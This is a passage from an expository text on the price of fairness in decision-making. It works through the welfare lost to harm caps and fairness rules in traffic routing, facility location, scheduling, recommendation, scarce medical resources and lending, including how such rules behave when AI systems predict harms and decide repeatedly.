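Every rule in the table except the first gives the long routes something, but α alone doesn't determine how much. In this network the short routes get 3^(1/α) times as much as the long ones, and another network would have a different ratio. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) makes the general criticism that it is often unclear in advance which α suits an application, so analysts try several values and check afterwards whether the results are acceptable. For four parties, Bertsimas and colleagues suggest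 an α of about 3 if a manager will accept at most a 20 per cent drop in the worst-off party's benefit compared with max-min fairness. More recently, *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) adapts α-fairness as a training objective for groups of AI agents.

None of these rules guarantees a cap or a floor of the operator's choosing. Suppose ten people share a machine for an hour. Nine have jobs that take 6 minutes and the tenth has a job that takes the whole hour. Proportional fairness gives everyone 6 minutes, which finishes nine jobs and a tenth of the last one. This is also the utilitarian optimum, so the rule loses no total welfare, but it does nothing extra for the tenth person. Max-min fairness would complete 53 per cent of every job. An operator could therefore keep a promise to complete at least 30 per cent of everyone's job, but not by using proportional fairness.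 Bertsimas and colleagues show that, under α-fairness with n people, the worst-off person's benefit can be as small as on the order of n^(−1/α) times the best achievable minimum. For proportional fairness (α = 1) and a million people, this is roughly one millionth.

The protection can vanish when the rule applies to harms. Minimising the product of harms would be useless, because reducing one person's harm to zero makes the product zero. Cookson and colleagues instead examine a version that requires the percentage changes in harm from switching to any alternative to add up to zero or more. If two people must divide a chore that would harm either of them equally, splitting it evenly satisfies this rule. So does giving it all to one person, because shifting any of it to the other would raise the other's harm from zero, which counts as an infinite percentage increase.

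## For which kinds of decision is the loss small however many people are affected?

A cap can multiply total harm by almost the number of people affected, but in some kinds of decision the factor stays below 2 however many people the system serves. The best-understood example is traffic routing.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from the same suburb to the same city centre each morning, and a navigation system tells each which of two roads to take. The bridge takes one minute for every 100 drivers who use it. The ring road always takes 41 minutes. Total travel time is lowest when 2,050 drivers take the bridge, which then takes 20.5 minutes, and the other 1,950 take the ring road. The average journey is 30.5 minutes. If the city caps every journey at 40 minutes, the ring road is too slow, so everyone must take the bridge, which then takes 40 minutes. The cap multiplies total travel time by 1.31,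 although the general bound would allow a factor of almost 4,000.

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2007), in *Fast, Fair, and Efficient Flows in Networks*, prove that this factor never exceeds 4/3 in any road network with one origin, one destination and *linear congestion*. Linear congestion means that the time on each road is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic. The proof goes through the *equilibrium*, the traffic pattern in which no driver could save time by changing route. All journeys in equilibrium take equally long, because drivers on a slower route would otherwise switch. Call the plan with the shortest possible longest journey the min-max plan. Then

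average journey in the min-max plan ≤ longest journey in the min-max plan ≤ longest journey in equilibrium = average journey in equilibrium ≤ 4/3 × lowest possible average.

The last step is an older result about selfish drivers, and it has a short proof.

1. Freeze each road's travel time at its equilibrium level. Every driver is already on a fastest route, so no other traffic pattern has a lower total at these frozen times.
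2. Now take the pattern with the lowest real total. Suppose a road carries traffic f in equilibrium and x in this pattern, and each unit of traffic adds q to its travel time. Freezing the times overstates this pattern's total on that road by q(f − x)x.
3. The product (f − x)x is never more than f²/4, so the overstatement is at most qf²/4. The road's own total in equilibrium is at least qf², so the overstatement is at most a quarter of it.
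4. Adding up the roads, the equilibrium total is at most the lowest total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. It is therefore at most 4/3 of the lowest total.

This argument does not depend on the number of drivers. The bound also holds for every feasible cap, because the min-max plan meets any cap that some plan can meet. The bound is tight, because the factor in the bridge example approaches 4/3 as the ring road's time falls towards 40 minutes.

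The limit is higher when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. It is about 1.63 if travel time grows with the square of traffic, 1.90 if it grows with the cube, and 2.15 if it grows with the fourth power, as in a US Bureau of Public Roads formula that road engineers often use.

The loss may be far below these limits. In an example from Correa and colleagues, all traffic passes through two identical stages, each with a choice of two roads. If a fraction x of the drivers uses a road, the travel time is x² on the fast road and 1.5x² + 1 on the slow one.

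| Plan | Average journey | Longest journey |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total | 1.366 | between 1.62 and 2.29 |
| Min-max | 1.424 | 1.6 |
| Equilibrium | 2 | 2 |

The tightest feasible cap, 1.6, raises the average by 4.2 per cent. The first row has a range because the lowest total determines only how many drivers use each road, not how the system combines roads into routes. If the system sends nobody down the slow road twice, the longest journey is 1.62. A cap of 1.63 therefore does not raise the average, but tightening it by about 2 per cent, to 1.6, causes the full 4.2 per cent increase.

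### Several origins

With several origins or destinations, equilibrium journeys differ in length, so the longest no longer equals the average and the chain of reasoning no longer holds. Correa and colleagues construct networks with several origins in which the longest equilibrium journey exceeds the shortest possible one by a factor that grows with the number of junctions. This result concerns the equilibrium, but the loss from the cap can also grow without limit.

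Suppose a highway has 100 sections, each with 1,000 local drivers who drive only that section. Driving a section takes 1.2 minutes with 1,000 local drivers on it, and the time falls in proportion to their number. One truck must drive the whole highway, which takes 120 minutes. The only way to cut the truck's time to 60 minutes is to move half the local drivers to side roads, where each trip takes 20 minutes. Total travel time then rises from about 120,000 minutes to about 1,030,000, a factor of 8.6. If the same highway had 1,000 sections, each a tenth as long and with 1,000 local drivers of its own, the factor would be more than 80.

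Limiting detours instead of journey times restores the bound. *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion* (Jahn, Möhring and colleagues, 2002) measures each route by its travel time in equilibrium, and lets the system recommend only routes that are at most, say, 2 per cent longer by this measure than the shortest one for the same trip. The equilibrium always meets this limit, so the best routing within the limit can't have a higher total travel time than the equilibrium. The four-step proof holds even when trips have different origins, so with linear congestion the factor is again at most 4/3.

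Jahn and colleagues tested the method on seven road networks, using the fourth-power formula. The table gives total travel time relative to the lowest possible total. The last two columns compare drivers making the same trip. Each figure in them is the multiple of the fastest driver's time that 99 per cent of drivers did not exceed.

| Network | Excess in equilibrium | Excess with 2% detour limit | Slow-to-fast ratio, no limit | Slow-to-fast ratio, 2% limit |
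|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 3.5% | 0.8% | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Winnipeg | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Chicago (simplified) | 2.2% | 0.4% | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| Berlin | 4.4% | 1.7% | 1.44 | 1.21 |
| Three central Berlin districts | 6.9% | 2.1% | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Neukölln | 9.4% | 3.0% | 1.56 | 1.30 |
| Friedrichshain | 15.4% | 5.1% | 2.06 | 1.65 |

The target accuracy of the calculations was half a per cent, so the smallest differences mean little. A 2 per cent limit on detours is much weaker than a 2 per cent limit on delay. In Friedrichshain, some drivers still took 65 per cent longer than others making the same trip. The result also depends on how routes are measured. When Jahn and colleagues used travel times on empty roads, any limit in Neukölln tighter than 40 per cent made total travel time longer than in equilibrium.

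*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, 2021) limits the ratio between the travel times that drivers actually experience. Its method minimises a weighted average of total travel time and the quantity that the equilibrium minimises. On real road networks, this halved the unfairness while adding at most 2 per cent to total travel time.

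A single driver's slow journey can determine a worst-case ratio like this one. In *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026) therefore propose limiting the ratio of the average journey time to the fastest. They prove that total travel time is never higher under this limit than under an equal limit on the ratio of the slowest journey to the fastest. On four networks, it was lower in all but one comparison. But the new limit no longer protects the worst-off driver. If 99 drivers take 10 minutes and one takes an hour, the average is only 5 per cent above the fastest.

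Rotating who bears a harm can protect each person's average without increasing the total harm. Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*, give the example of three drivers who each take 5 minutes without coordination. Coordination can cut this to 3 minutes for two of them, but the third then takes 6. If they take turns on the slow route, each averages 4 minutes over three days, and total travel time is as low as possible every day. In a simulation of Barcelona, the median rotation took 11 days to equalise drivers' averages, although 5 per cent took more than 90 days. This works because drivers making the same trip are interchangeable and travel repeatedly. A cap of 5 minutes on each journey would still rule out the slow route.

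### Placing clinics and other facilities

When the decision is where to put a facility, the loss can grow with the number of people affected, so no constant limit like 4/3 holds. Suppose 99 people live at the start of a road and one person lives 2 km along it. A clinic at the start gives a total distance of 2 km. Capping everyone's distance at 1 km forces the clinic to the 1 km mark, which gives a total of 100 km, 50 times as much. With n people in the same arrangement, the factor is n/2.

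Doubling the cap to 2 km removes the loss entirely, and for any single facility, tripling a cap that some site can meet is always enough to do so. If some site is within t of everyone, the site with the lowest total distance is within 3t of everyone. Let c be the first site and m the second. The average distance to m is no greater than the average distance to c, which is at most t, so at least one person lives within t of m. Anyone else can get to m by going to c, then to that person's home and then to m, and each leg is at most t.

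With several facilities, loosening the cap may not reduce the loss. Suppose two towns of 10,000 people each are 1 km apart, one house stands 100 km away, and there is money for two clinics. If each town gets a clinic, only the person in the remote house has to travel, and the total distance is 100 km. If nobody may travel more than 1 km, one clinic has to be at the house and the other has to serve both towns, which raises the total to 10,000 km. A cap of 4 km or even 50 km leads to the same hundredfold increase.

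Published guarantees for such problems may not limit the loss caused by the cap. Alamdari and Shmoys combine *k-median*, the problem of choosing k sites to minimise total distance, with *k-centre*, which minimises the longest distance. *Individually Fair Facility Location* (2026) reports that their algorithm finds sites for which the total is at most 8 times the lowest possible under the cap, and nobody travels more than 4 times the cap. A later algorithm reduces the first factor to just over 3 but lets people travel up to 7 times the cap. Both guarantees compare the algorithm's total with that of the best plan that meets the original cap. For the two towns, that plan's total is 10,000 km, not 100 km, so the factor of 8 measures how well a fast algorithm does and doesn't limit how much the cap increases total distance.

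Caps that depend on where people live can avoid the problem. *Individual Fairness for k-Clustering* (Mahabadi and Vakilian, 2020) sets each person's cap at the distance within which a fraction 1/k of the population lives, where k is the number of clinics, so people in remote houses get looser caps than people with many neighbours. With two clinics, the person 100 km away has a cap of 100 km and everyone in the towns has a cap of 1 km, so a clinic in each town meets every cap without increasing the total distance. It isn't always possible to meet such caps exactly. *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Individually Fair Clustering* (Vakilian and Yalçıner, 2021) gives a method that keeps each person within 3 times their cap and the total distance within just over 7 times the lowest possible under the original caps.

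As in dividing a cake, a bound on the loss may hold for any number of people while the guarantee to each person shrinks as the number grows. Lam, Aziz and colleagues (2023), in *Proportional Fairness in Obnoxious Facility Location*, study facilities that people want to be far from, such as a garbage dump on a road. On a road of length 1, they require the dump to be at least 1/(2n) from each of n people, which is always possible. This requirement at most halves the greatest achievable total distance between people and the dump, for every n. But on a 10 km road, the guaranteed distance is 50 metres for a hundred people and 5 millimetres for a million.

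### Scheduling jobs

In scheduling, a slightly looser cap can remove a very large loss. Suppose a data centre has 100 identical servers, 99 jobs that take an hour each and 3,600 jobs that take a second each. The total wait for jobs to finish is lowest if the servers share the short jobs equally and then start the long ones, which finish after 60 minutes and 36 seconds. The waits add up to 118 hours. With a cap of 60 minutes, each long job finishes 36 seconds sooner, but 99 servers must start the long jobs immediately and the short jobs all queue for the last server. The waits then add up to about 1,900 hours, 16 times as much.

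If the cap is twice the tightest feasible one, the loss is always at most a factor of 2, by an argument from Clifford Stein and Joel Wein. Let T be the shortest time in which the servers can finish everything.

1. Take the schedule with the lowest total wait and keep only the jobs that it finishes by time T.
2. At time T, start the remaining jobs, following the schedule that finishes everything in time T. They are all done by 2T.
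3. Each remaining job would have finished after T in the original schedule and now finishes by 2T, so its wait at most doubles.

This guarantee is stronger than the one for clinics because it is measured against the lowest total possible without a cap. It holds for any number of jobs and servers.

### Decisions that do nearly as well by every standard

An operator may not know in advance whether people will judge a system by total welfare, by the welfare of the worst-off person, or by something in between, such as the welfare of the worst-off tenth. Some researchers have looked for one decision that is close to the best by all these standards.

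Bertsimas and colleagues describe two such results. One is by Kumar and Kleinberg (2000), who studied bandwidth, scheduling and facility location. They rank the people under each decision from worst off to best off, then look for a decision that gives the person at every rank at least 1/c of what any other decision gives the person at that rank. Applied to the lowest rank, this means the worst-off person gets at least 1/c of the most that any decision could give the worst-off person. Summed over all ranks, it means the total is at least 1/c of the largest possible total. How small c can be depends on the details of the problem.

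Goel and Meyerson (2006) show more generally that some allocation is within a factor α of the best by essentially every standard of fairness, where α grows with the logarithm of the price of max-min fairness. For a million people with equal maxima, max-min fairness can reduce total benefit by a factor of about 250,000. The natural logarithm of 250,000 is only about 12, so the worst-case loss under their allocation is moderate.

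Under the compromise, the worst-off person, too, may get only 1/α of the best possible floor. An operator who cares only about the total and the floor can do better by guaranteeing half the best floor, which leaves more than half the best possible total if the outcome set is convex. The extra factor in Goel and Meyerson's result comes from also satisfying all the standards between those two. Bertsimas and colleagues have another reservation, which is that max-min and proportional fairness each follow from a list of principles that a fair rule should satisfy, but nobody has a comparable list for approximately fair allocations. It is therefore hard to judge which of the principles such allocations still satisfy.

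### When protection is free

Suppose four flights should take off at 9:00, 9:05, 9:10 and 9:15, but a storm leaves only the slots at 9:30, 9:40, 9:50 and 10:00. The total delay is 150 minutes whichever flight gets which slot, because swapping two flights adds as many minutes to one delay as it takes from the other. Keeping the original order gives a longest delay of 45 minutes, the shortest possible, so capping each flight's delay at 45 minutes doesn't increase the total. If the operator counts passenger-minutes instead, swapping a full aircraft with an empty one does change the total.

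A *polymatroid* is a general structure in which every *Pareto-optimal* outcome has the same total benefit. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Each group S of people has a ceiling f(S) on its combined benefit, and every list of benefits within these ceilings is achievable. Adding a person to a group must raise its ceiling by no more than adding the same person to a smaller group within it.

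For example, a laboratory has 10 hours on a new machine and 20 on an old one. Ann's work runs only on the new machine, Bob's only on the old one, and Carol's on either. Each hour is worth 1 unit to whoever can use it. The total is 30 units whether Carol gets all 30 hours, Ann gets 10 and Bob gets 20, or all three get 10 each.

The proof that this always happens has three steps.

1. In a Pareto-optimal outcome, everyone belongs to at least one group that has reached its ceiling. Otherwise that person could gain without affecting anybody.
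2. If groups S and T have both reached their ceilings, so has the group that combines them. Diminishing increments mean that the ceiling of the combined group is at most f(S) + f(T) minus the ceiling of the overlap. This is no more than the combined group already gets.
3. Merging such groups one after another eventually includes everyone. The total therefore equals the ceiling for the whole population, which is the same for every Pareto-optimal outcome.

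Any floor that can be met then causes no loss of total welfare. The operator can start from a decision that meets the floor and keep improving people's outcomes until nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and the total will be as large as possible. This is true even if each person has a different floor.

Bertsimas and colleagues credit the result to Chakrabarty and colleagues (2009) and call its condition somewhat restrictive. The condition fails whenever an hour on the machine is worth more to Ann than to Carol. It also fails in the three-link network, where a unit of traffic on a long route displaces three units on short routes.

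### How to check a new problem

In routing, the loss is small because the worst-off driver's shortest possible journey isn't much longer than the average journey without a cap. This comparison gives a test for any problem in which harms are never negative. At the tightest feasible cap t, the average harm is at most t, and no looser cap leads to a higher total. For every feasible cap, therefore,

price ≤ tightest feasible cap / average harm at the utilitarian optimum.

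| Problem | Tightest cap | Average without a cap | Limit on the price | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge and ring road | 40 min | 30.5 min | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Two stages of two roads | 1.6 | 1.366 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| Jobs on 100 servers | 60 min | 1.9 min | 31 | 16 |
| One clinic, 100 people | 1 km | 0.02 km | 50 | 50 |

The ratio is small when even the best plan causes widespread harm, as with congestion that slows everyone down. It is large when the best plan leaves one person far worse off and nearly everyone else almost unharmed. An analyst who expects a system to grow should check how the ratio changes as people join. Adding drivers to the same two roads raises both the tightest cap and the average. When more people join at the start of the clinic's road, the cap stays at 1 km but the average falls towards zero, so the ratio grows.

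Even when the ratio is large, protecting the worst-off person may cause no loss, for the same reason that it caused none for the four flights. The analyst should also check how much harm other people take on for each unit that the worst-off person is spared. If the exchange is always one for one, the cap doesn't reduce total welfare. In the highway example, saving one truck an hour took more than 900,000 minutes of local drivers' time.

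The tightest cap may be hard to calculate. Correa and colleagues show that finding the min-max plan is computationally intractable in general (*NP-hard*), even with linear congestion and a single origin. But any decision that meets the operator's cap gives an upper limit on the loss. In routing, the equilibrium is easy to compute and often good enough.

Finally, the analyst can loosen the cap by a few per cent and solve the problem again. If the loss disappears, as it does for the servers when the cap rises from 60 minutes to 61, it came from the exact number the operator chose. For the two towns and the remote house, the loss stays the same until the cap reaches 99 km, so the operator has to decide whether one person's journey matters more than those of 10,000 others.

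## Do the bounds hold for deployed AI systems?

The bounds on the welfare lost to a cap assume that the decision-maker knows how much each option harms each person, decides once, and wants the smallest total harm. An AI system in use may serve a million people, work from predictions, decide again every day and maximise its operator's profit. The factor-n bound on harm still holds under most of these changes, but it often becomes too loose to be useful. It fails when people misreport their harms or when the model leaves out people the decision affects.

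### A million people

Both general bounds still hold for a million people, but they rule out almost nothing. A cap could multiply total harm by nearly a million, and max-min fairness could lose 99.9996 per cent of total benefit. These are worst cases, and the losses in ordinary cases can be much smaller.

Glazner and Leshem (2026), in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, study how to divide indivisible items among people whose value for each item is drawn independently at random. In this setting, the loss from max-min fairness approaches zero as the number of people grows, if extremely high values are rare enough.

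With n people and n items, max-min fairness gives the worst-off person an item whose value is exceeded by only about (ln n)/n of all randomly drawn values. For 100 people that fraction is 4.6 per cent, so if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst-off person gets about 0.95. No item is worth more than 1, so max-min fairness loses at most about 5 per cent of the total. For a million people it loses at most about 0.0014 per cent. The loss is small because each person likes many items almost as much as their favourite, so people rarely have to compete. The loss shrinks more slowly when a few values are far above the average. If values follow an exponential distribution, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 22 per cent for a million people.

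All of this depends on people wanting different things. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, find a similar pattern on platforms that guarantee every item, such as a new research paper, a minimum benefit from being recommended. If users are evenly split over which of two papers they prefer, the platform can show everyone their favourite and both papers benefit, but if all users prefer the same paper, each recommendation of the other makes somebody worse off. For two types of user with opposite tastes, they prove that the loss to the worst-off user is smallest when the types are equally common and grows as one type comes to dominate. Their prototype for recommending preprints also showed steeper trade-offs among users with similar tastes.

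An operator with a million users can therefore learn little from n alone. The ratio of the tightest feasible cap to the average harm is more informative because it is calculated from the system's own data.

### Counting groups instead of people

An operator can make n small by treating groups as the stakeholders. If a million users form ten groups of 100,000, a cap on each group's combined harm multiplies total harm by less than ten. That bound is fairly tight, but the cap again limits only each group's total, so it could allow 100 units of harm to each of 1,000 people in a group whose average harm is 1 unit. Smaller groups would protect individuals better, but with 1,000 groups the bound rises to a factor of 1,000.

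A rule about group averages can also lead to odd choices within a group. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, consider all possible rules for making yes-or-no decisions from people's predicted chances of success, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. The rules with the best trade-off between the decision-maker's goals and fairness to groups apply a separate threshold to each group. Under some measures of fairness, the best rule selects people *below* a threshold, so it prefers those less likely to succeed. This can happen if the weaker candidates gain more from being selected, because choosing them can then raise the group's average with the least loss to the decision-maker's goals.

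### Harms the system has to predict

A system can cap only the harms it predicts. The factor-n bound holds for the predicted figures however inaccurate they are, but users care about the harm they actually suffer.

*Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (Osei, 2026) shows how much predicted and true benefits can differ. Osei's system divides a budget so that two groups have equal average predicted benefits. In the simplest case, each group has one person, and the system predicts that either would gain 2 units from the whole budget, so it gives each of them half. If the second person would really gain only 1 unit from the whole budget, the true benefits are 1 and 0.5.

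Osei also tested the rule on US Census data, with a trained model predicting people's incomes. Equalising the groups' predicted benefits left about 34 per cent of the true disparity in California and 36 per cent in Texas, and an operator could not have detected this from the predictions. In simulations, the average violation was about the same for 500 people as for 8,000, so serving more people does not reduce the error. Osei's rule requires equality rather than a cap, but a cap on predicted harm can also fail when the predictions are wrong.

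The obvious remedy for prediction errors is a safety margin. In the lottery between plan A, which puts 10 units of harm on one of ten people, and plan B, which puts 4 units on each of them, a cap of 7 on each person's expected harm gave an expected total harm of 25. If predictions may be wrong by 1 unit, the operator can lower the cap to 6. The lottery must then choose plan B two times in three, which raises the expected total to 30. Each further unit of margin adds 5, and if the margin exceeds 3, neither plan nor any lottery between them meets the cap.

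A version of the factor-n bound also holds for true harms if no prediction is wrong by more than e and the system leaves a margin of e, keeping everyone's predicted harm to at most t − e.

1. Nobody's true harm exceeds t, so the true total is at most nt.
2. If the capped system chooses differently than it would have without the cap, its original choice gave somebody a predicted harm above t − e. That person's true harm would have been more than t − 2e.
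3. The cap therefore multiplies the true total by less than n × t/(t − 2e).

With a cap of 7 and prediction errors of up to 1, the limit is 1.4n instead of n. If errors can be as large as half the cap, there is no limit.

The necessary margin depends on the number of people. If errors are independent and normally distributed, an operator who wants to be 95 per cent sure that nobody's harm exceeds the cap needs a margin of 2.6 standard deviations for ten people and 5.3 for a million.

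Large numbers of people also cause false alarms, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose everyone's true harm under some plan is 5, the cap is 7, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| People | Average of the largest estimate | Chance that somebody appears to exceed the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 7.2 | 96% |
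| 1,000,000 | 7.4 | almost 100% |

With a million people, the system will almost certainly reject this plan even though nobody's harm would come near the cap, so any resulting increase in total harm protects no one.

The opposite mistake becomes more likely when the system compares many plans. Suppose it considers 100 plans, each of which would actually harm one person by 8 units. With the same errors, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one will appear to meet the cap of 7. A system that searches for permitted plans will tend to find the ones whose harms it has underestimated.

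When goods arrive one at a time, a fair division method has to rely to some extent on accurate predictions. *Online Fair Division with Budget Constraints* (2026) shows this for deterministic methods that always satisfy a form of envy-freeness when their predictions are correct. For every such method, there is a problem in which the violation of envy-freeness is almost as large as the prediction error, even with only two people who value everything alike. To be fair if the prediction is right, the method must give the two people nearly all the low-value goods that arrive first. If valuable goods then arrive unexpectedly, neither person has enough room left for them.

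Prediction error can also determine who loses out when a system protects somebody else. Suppose a streaming service guarantees every film some viewers. Its regular users value one of two popular films at 1 and the other at 0, and they value a niche film at 0.2. The service knows nothing about a new user's taste, so it predicts a value of 0.5 for each popular film and 0.2 for the niche film. A regular user who is shown the niche film appears to lose 80 per cent of their best outcome, while a new user appears to lose only 60 per cent. A service that wants to protect its worst-off user will therefore show the niche film to new users, even though they actually lose 80 per cent too.

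Greenwood and colleagues prove that guarantees to items can, in the worst case, make poor predictions more harmful to users with little data. In their test with preprints, these users did get poor recommendations, but the guarantees did not make this worse on average.

### When the system knows one group better than another

Prediction is especially important when a resource is scarce. Bachmat and Livni Navon model a predictor that estimates each person's chance of needing a resource, such as a specialist appointment, that only a small fraction of the population can receive. The operator sets a threshold for each group and serves the people whose estimates are above it.

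The groups may have equal needs but differ in how much the predictor knows about them. Bachmat and Livni Navon say a group has the information advantage if, for every threshold past some point, a larger share of its members score above it. Without a fairness rule, that group gets most of the places. Max-min fairness reverses this and gives the less-known group at least as many places per member as the other. A place given to the less-known group is less likely to reach someone in need, so that group needs more places to reach the same number of people in need.

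In the clinic with 1,000 appointments, 90 per cent of the people selected from one group were ill but only 2 per cent of those selected from the other, and max-min fairness reduced the number of ill people found from 900 to 39. The factor by which this number falls has no upper limit. If the illness were ten times rarer in the second group and the system still had no useful information about who had it, only 0.2 per cent of the people selected there would be ill. To find equally many ill people in each group, the clinic would have to give almost every appointment to the second group, and it would find only four in total, about 225 times fewer than 900.

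This does not contradict the 11.1 per cent limit on the loss for two stakeholders, because that limit requires equal maxima. All 1,000 appointments would find 900 ill people if given to the first group, but only 20 if given to the second. The groups have equal needs, but the information gap makes their maxima differ by a factor of 45. With that difference, the earlier two-stakeholder bound for a floor in absolute units allows a loss of up to 95.7 per cent, almost exactly what the clinic loses.

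Bachmat and Livni Navon offer two rules with a bounded loss. The first is a version of proportional fairness that weights each group by its size. With two equal groups, it always keeps at least half of the largest achievable benefit, apart from a small allowance for errors in the predicted probabilities. Under this rule, no switch to another decision can give one group a larger percentage gain than the other group's percentage loss. Giving everything to one group would take away 100 per cent of the other's benefit, so it can at most double the first group's benefit. Each group therefore already has at least half of its maximum, and the total is at least half of what any decision could achieve. In the clinic, the rule gives each group 500 appointments and finds 460 ill people, or 51 per cent of the maximum of 900.

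The guaranteed share of the maximum equals the better-known group's share of the population, so the guarantee is weaker when that group is small. If the group made up a tenth of the population and the success rates stayed the same, the rule would give it 100 appointments. The clinic would find 108 ill people, or 12 per cent of the maximum.

The second rule modifies *equal opportunity*, which requires the system to reach the same share of the people in need in every group. The modified rule, *achievable equal opportunity*, counts only the people the system could reach if it gave their group the whole resource. For the clinic, that is 900 people in the first group and 20 in the second. The clinic must reach the same fraction of each number, which again means giving each group 500 appointments. With m groups, the rule keeps at least 1/m of the largest benefit, and Bachmat and Livni Navon give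 an example that comes arbitrarily close to this limit. Taking turns provides the same guarantee for any list of maxima, and the rule matches it because it gives every group an equal fraction of its maximum.

Both rules limit the loss because they no longer fully compensate the second group for the system's poor information about it. Under either rule, the clinic finds 450 of the 1,000 ill people in the first group and 10 of the 1,000 in the second. Better information would help more than a weaker rule. If a new test raised the success rate in the second group from 2 to 10 per cent, the clinic would find 180 ill people under max-min fairness instead of 39, with 90 in each group.

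The loss is smaller in less extreme cases. In one simulation by Bachmat and Livni Navon, there was enough of the resource for 1 per cent of the population. The unconstrained system reached about 1.6 of every 23 people in need, while proportional fairness reached 1.3 and max-min fairness 1.1. In another simulation, with different groups and enough of the resource for 15 per cent of the population, max-min fairness reduced the number reached by only about 8 per cent.

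### Deciding again and again

When a system makes repeated decisions, the operator must choose whether to cap each person's harm per decision or in total. Suppose a system makes ten decisions that affect the same ten people. Each time, it either harms one person of its choice by 1 unit or harms everyone by 0.5 units.

| Rule | Best permitted plan | Total harm | Worst-off person's total |
|---|---|---|---|
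| At most 0.5 per person in each round | harm everyone every round | 50 | 5 |
| At most 5 per person over all rounds | harm each person once, in turn | 10 | 1 |

Both rules guarantee that nobody accumulates more than 5 units, but the per-round cap causes five times as much total harm as rotation and leaves everyone worse off. *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (2023) makes the same distinction between fairness in each round and fairness over all rounds, and shows that a sequence of allocations can be Pareto-optimal in each round but not overall. Here, neither option is better for everyone in a single round, but rotation is better for everyone over ten rounds.

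The factor-n bound still holds under either rule when decisions are repeated. If the cap applies to accumulated harm, the whole sequence counts as one large decision. If the cap applies to each round, the harm in that round is less than n times that of the least harmful option available, so the same limit holds for the sum of the rounds. This assumes that the choice in one round does not affect the options in later rounds.

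Rotation works only if the system can choose who bears the harm. Suppose the same person must bear it every time, perhaps because they live next to the site. Choosing the first option in k rounds and the second in the rest would give that person 5 + k/2 units of harm. A cumulative cap of 5 therefore rules out the first option in every round, and the total is again 50.

Like a cap on expected harm, a cumulative cap suits small harms such as short delays, but not a wrongful arrest.

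People who join late raise a different problem. Suppose everyone has already borne 20 units of harm and a newcomer has borne none. A system that always gives the next unit to the person with the lowest accumulated harm will give the newcomer the next 20. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) compares judging each allocation alone, counting the past in full, and giving older allocations less weight. Judging each allocation alone can let one person collect far more than another over time. Discounting old harms keeps some record of who has borne what but shortens the period in which the newcomer bears every harm.

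Decisions can also change people's future prospects. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies a lender that serves two groups. A borrower's score rises after a repaid loan and falls after a default. The fairness rule limits the gap between the groups' average scores after the lender's decisions. The price of fairness is the share of profit the lender loses because of the rule.

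Over a single round, this share can approach 100 per cent as the permitted gap shrinks to zero, even if the groups are nearly identical. In an example modelled on their proof, groups A and B each have 10,000 members. In each group, 9,900 members would probably default, so no lender serves them, and these members are alike across the two groups. The other 100 members of group A have a score of 601 and are certain to repay, while the other 100 in group B have a score of 600 and repay half the time. The lender gains 1 unit if a borrower repays and loses 1.1 if not, and the borrower's score rises or falls by 20 points accordingly.

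The group averages start 0.01 points apart. Serving all 100 good borrowers in group A would raise that group's average by 0.2 points. Lending to the 100 in group B would lose money and leave their average unchanged. If the permitted gap is 0.02 points, the lender can serve only five of group A's good borrowers and loses 95 per cent of its profit. The other 95 get no loan, and nobody in group B benefits.

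This result is possible because the rule limits the gap between group averages, rather than capping harm or setting a floor on scores. A floor that group B already met would not stop the lender from serving group A. The rule also lets an individual's score fall to any level as long as the averages stay close, and Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that group averages do not ensure fairness to individuals. The example is also unusual because a one-point difference in score separates borrowers who always repay from those who repay half the time.

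Jabbari and Wang find that the loss can become small over many rounds. They consider "investment" policies, under which the lender keeps serving everyone whose score it expects to rise, even if some of the early loans lose money. Because scores have a maximum, these borrowers eventually reach it or come close, and the gap between the two groups closes. The early losses also shrink relative to what the lender would otherwise have earned in total. If they cost the lender 10 units and every round would otherwise earn 1, the loss is 10 per cent over 100 rounds and 1 per cent over 1,000.

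The theorems behind this depend on strong assumptions. In one version, borrowers who get loans must rarely default, and each success must cut their chance of a later default to a third or less. The loss then shrinks to roughly the size of the default rate. In the other version, the lender gives each borrower several loans before updating the score, and the loss disappears with high probability. Both versions also require the permitted gap to be wide enough that the lender can ignore people who get no loans, so the low long-run loss comes partly from leaving the worst-off borrowers where they are.

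In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, the investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than the three alternatives, one of which maximised immediate profit, even though the repayment rates did not satisfy one of the assumptions. This suggests that a one-round figure can greatly overstate the welfare lost by protecting the worst-off when help today makes people better off later. But the theorems do not bound the long-run loss from a cap, and harms that compound would increase that loss.

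### Whose welfare the figures measure

Jabbari and Wang count only the lender's profit, as is common in research on AI systems. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) criticise the habit of using a model's accuracy to represent the decision-maker's interests and then trading it off against fairness in the predictions. They measure separately how well the decision-maker does, how well the people subject to the decisions do, and how a social planner would judge the distribution between groups.

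In their lending example, based on German credit data, the lender could keep about 98 per cent of its maximum profit under a rule that favoured the worst-off group. Removing all inequality between the groups reduced profit to below 75 per cent of the maximum. Neither figure measures the loss of total welfare, because both leave out borrowers' gains and losses.

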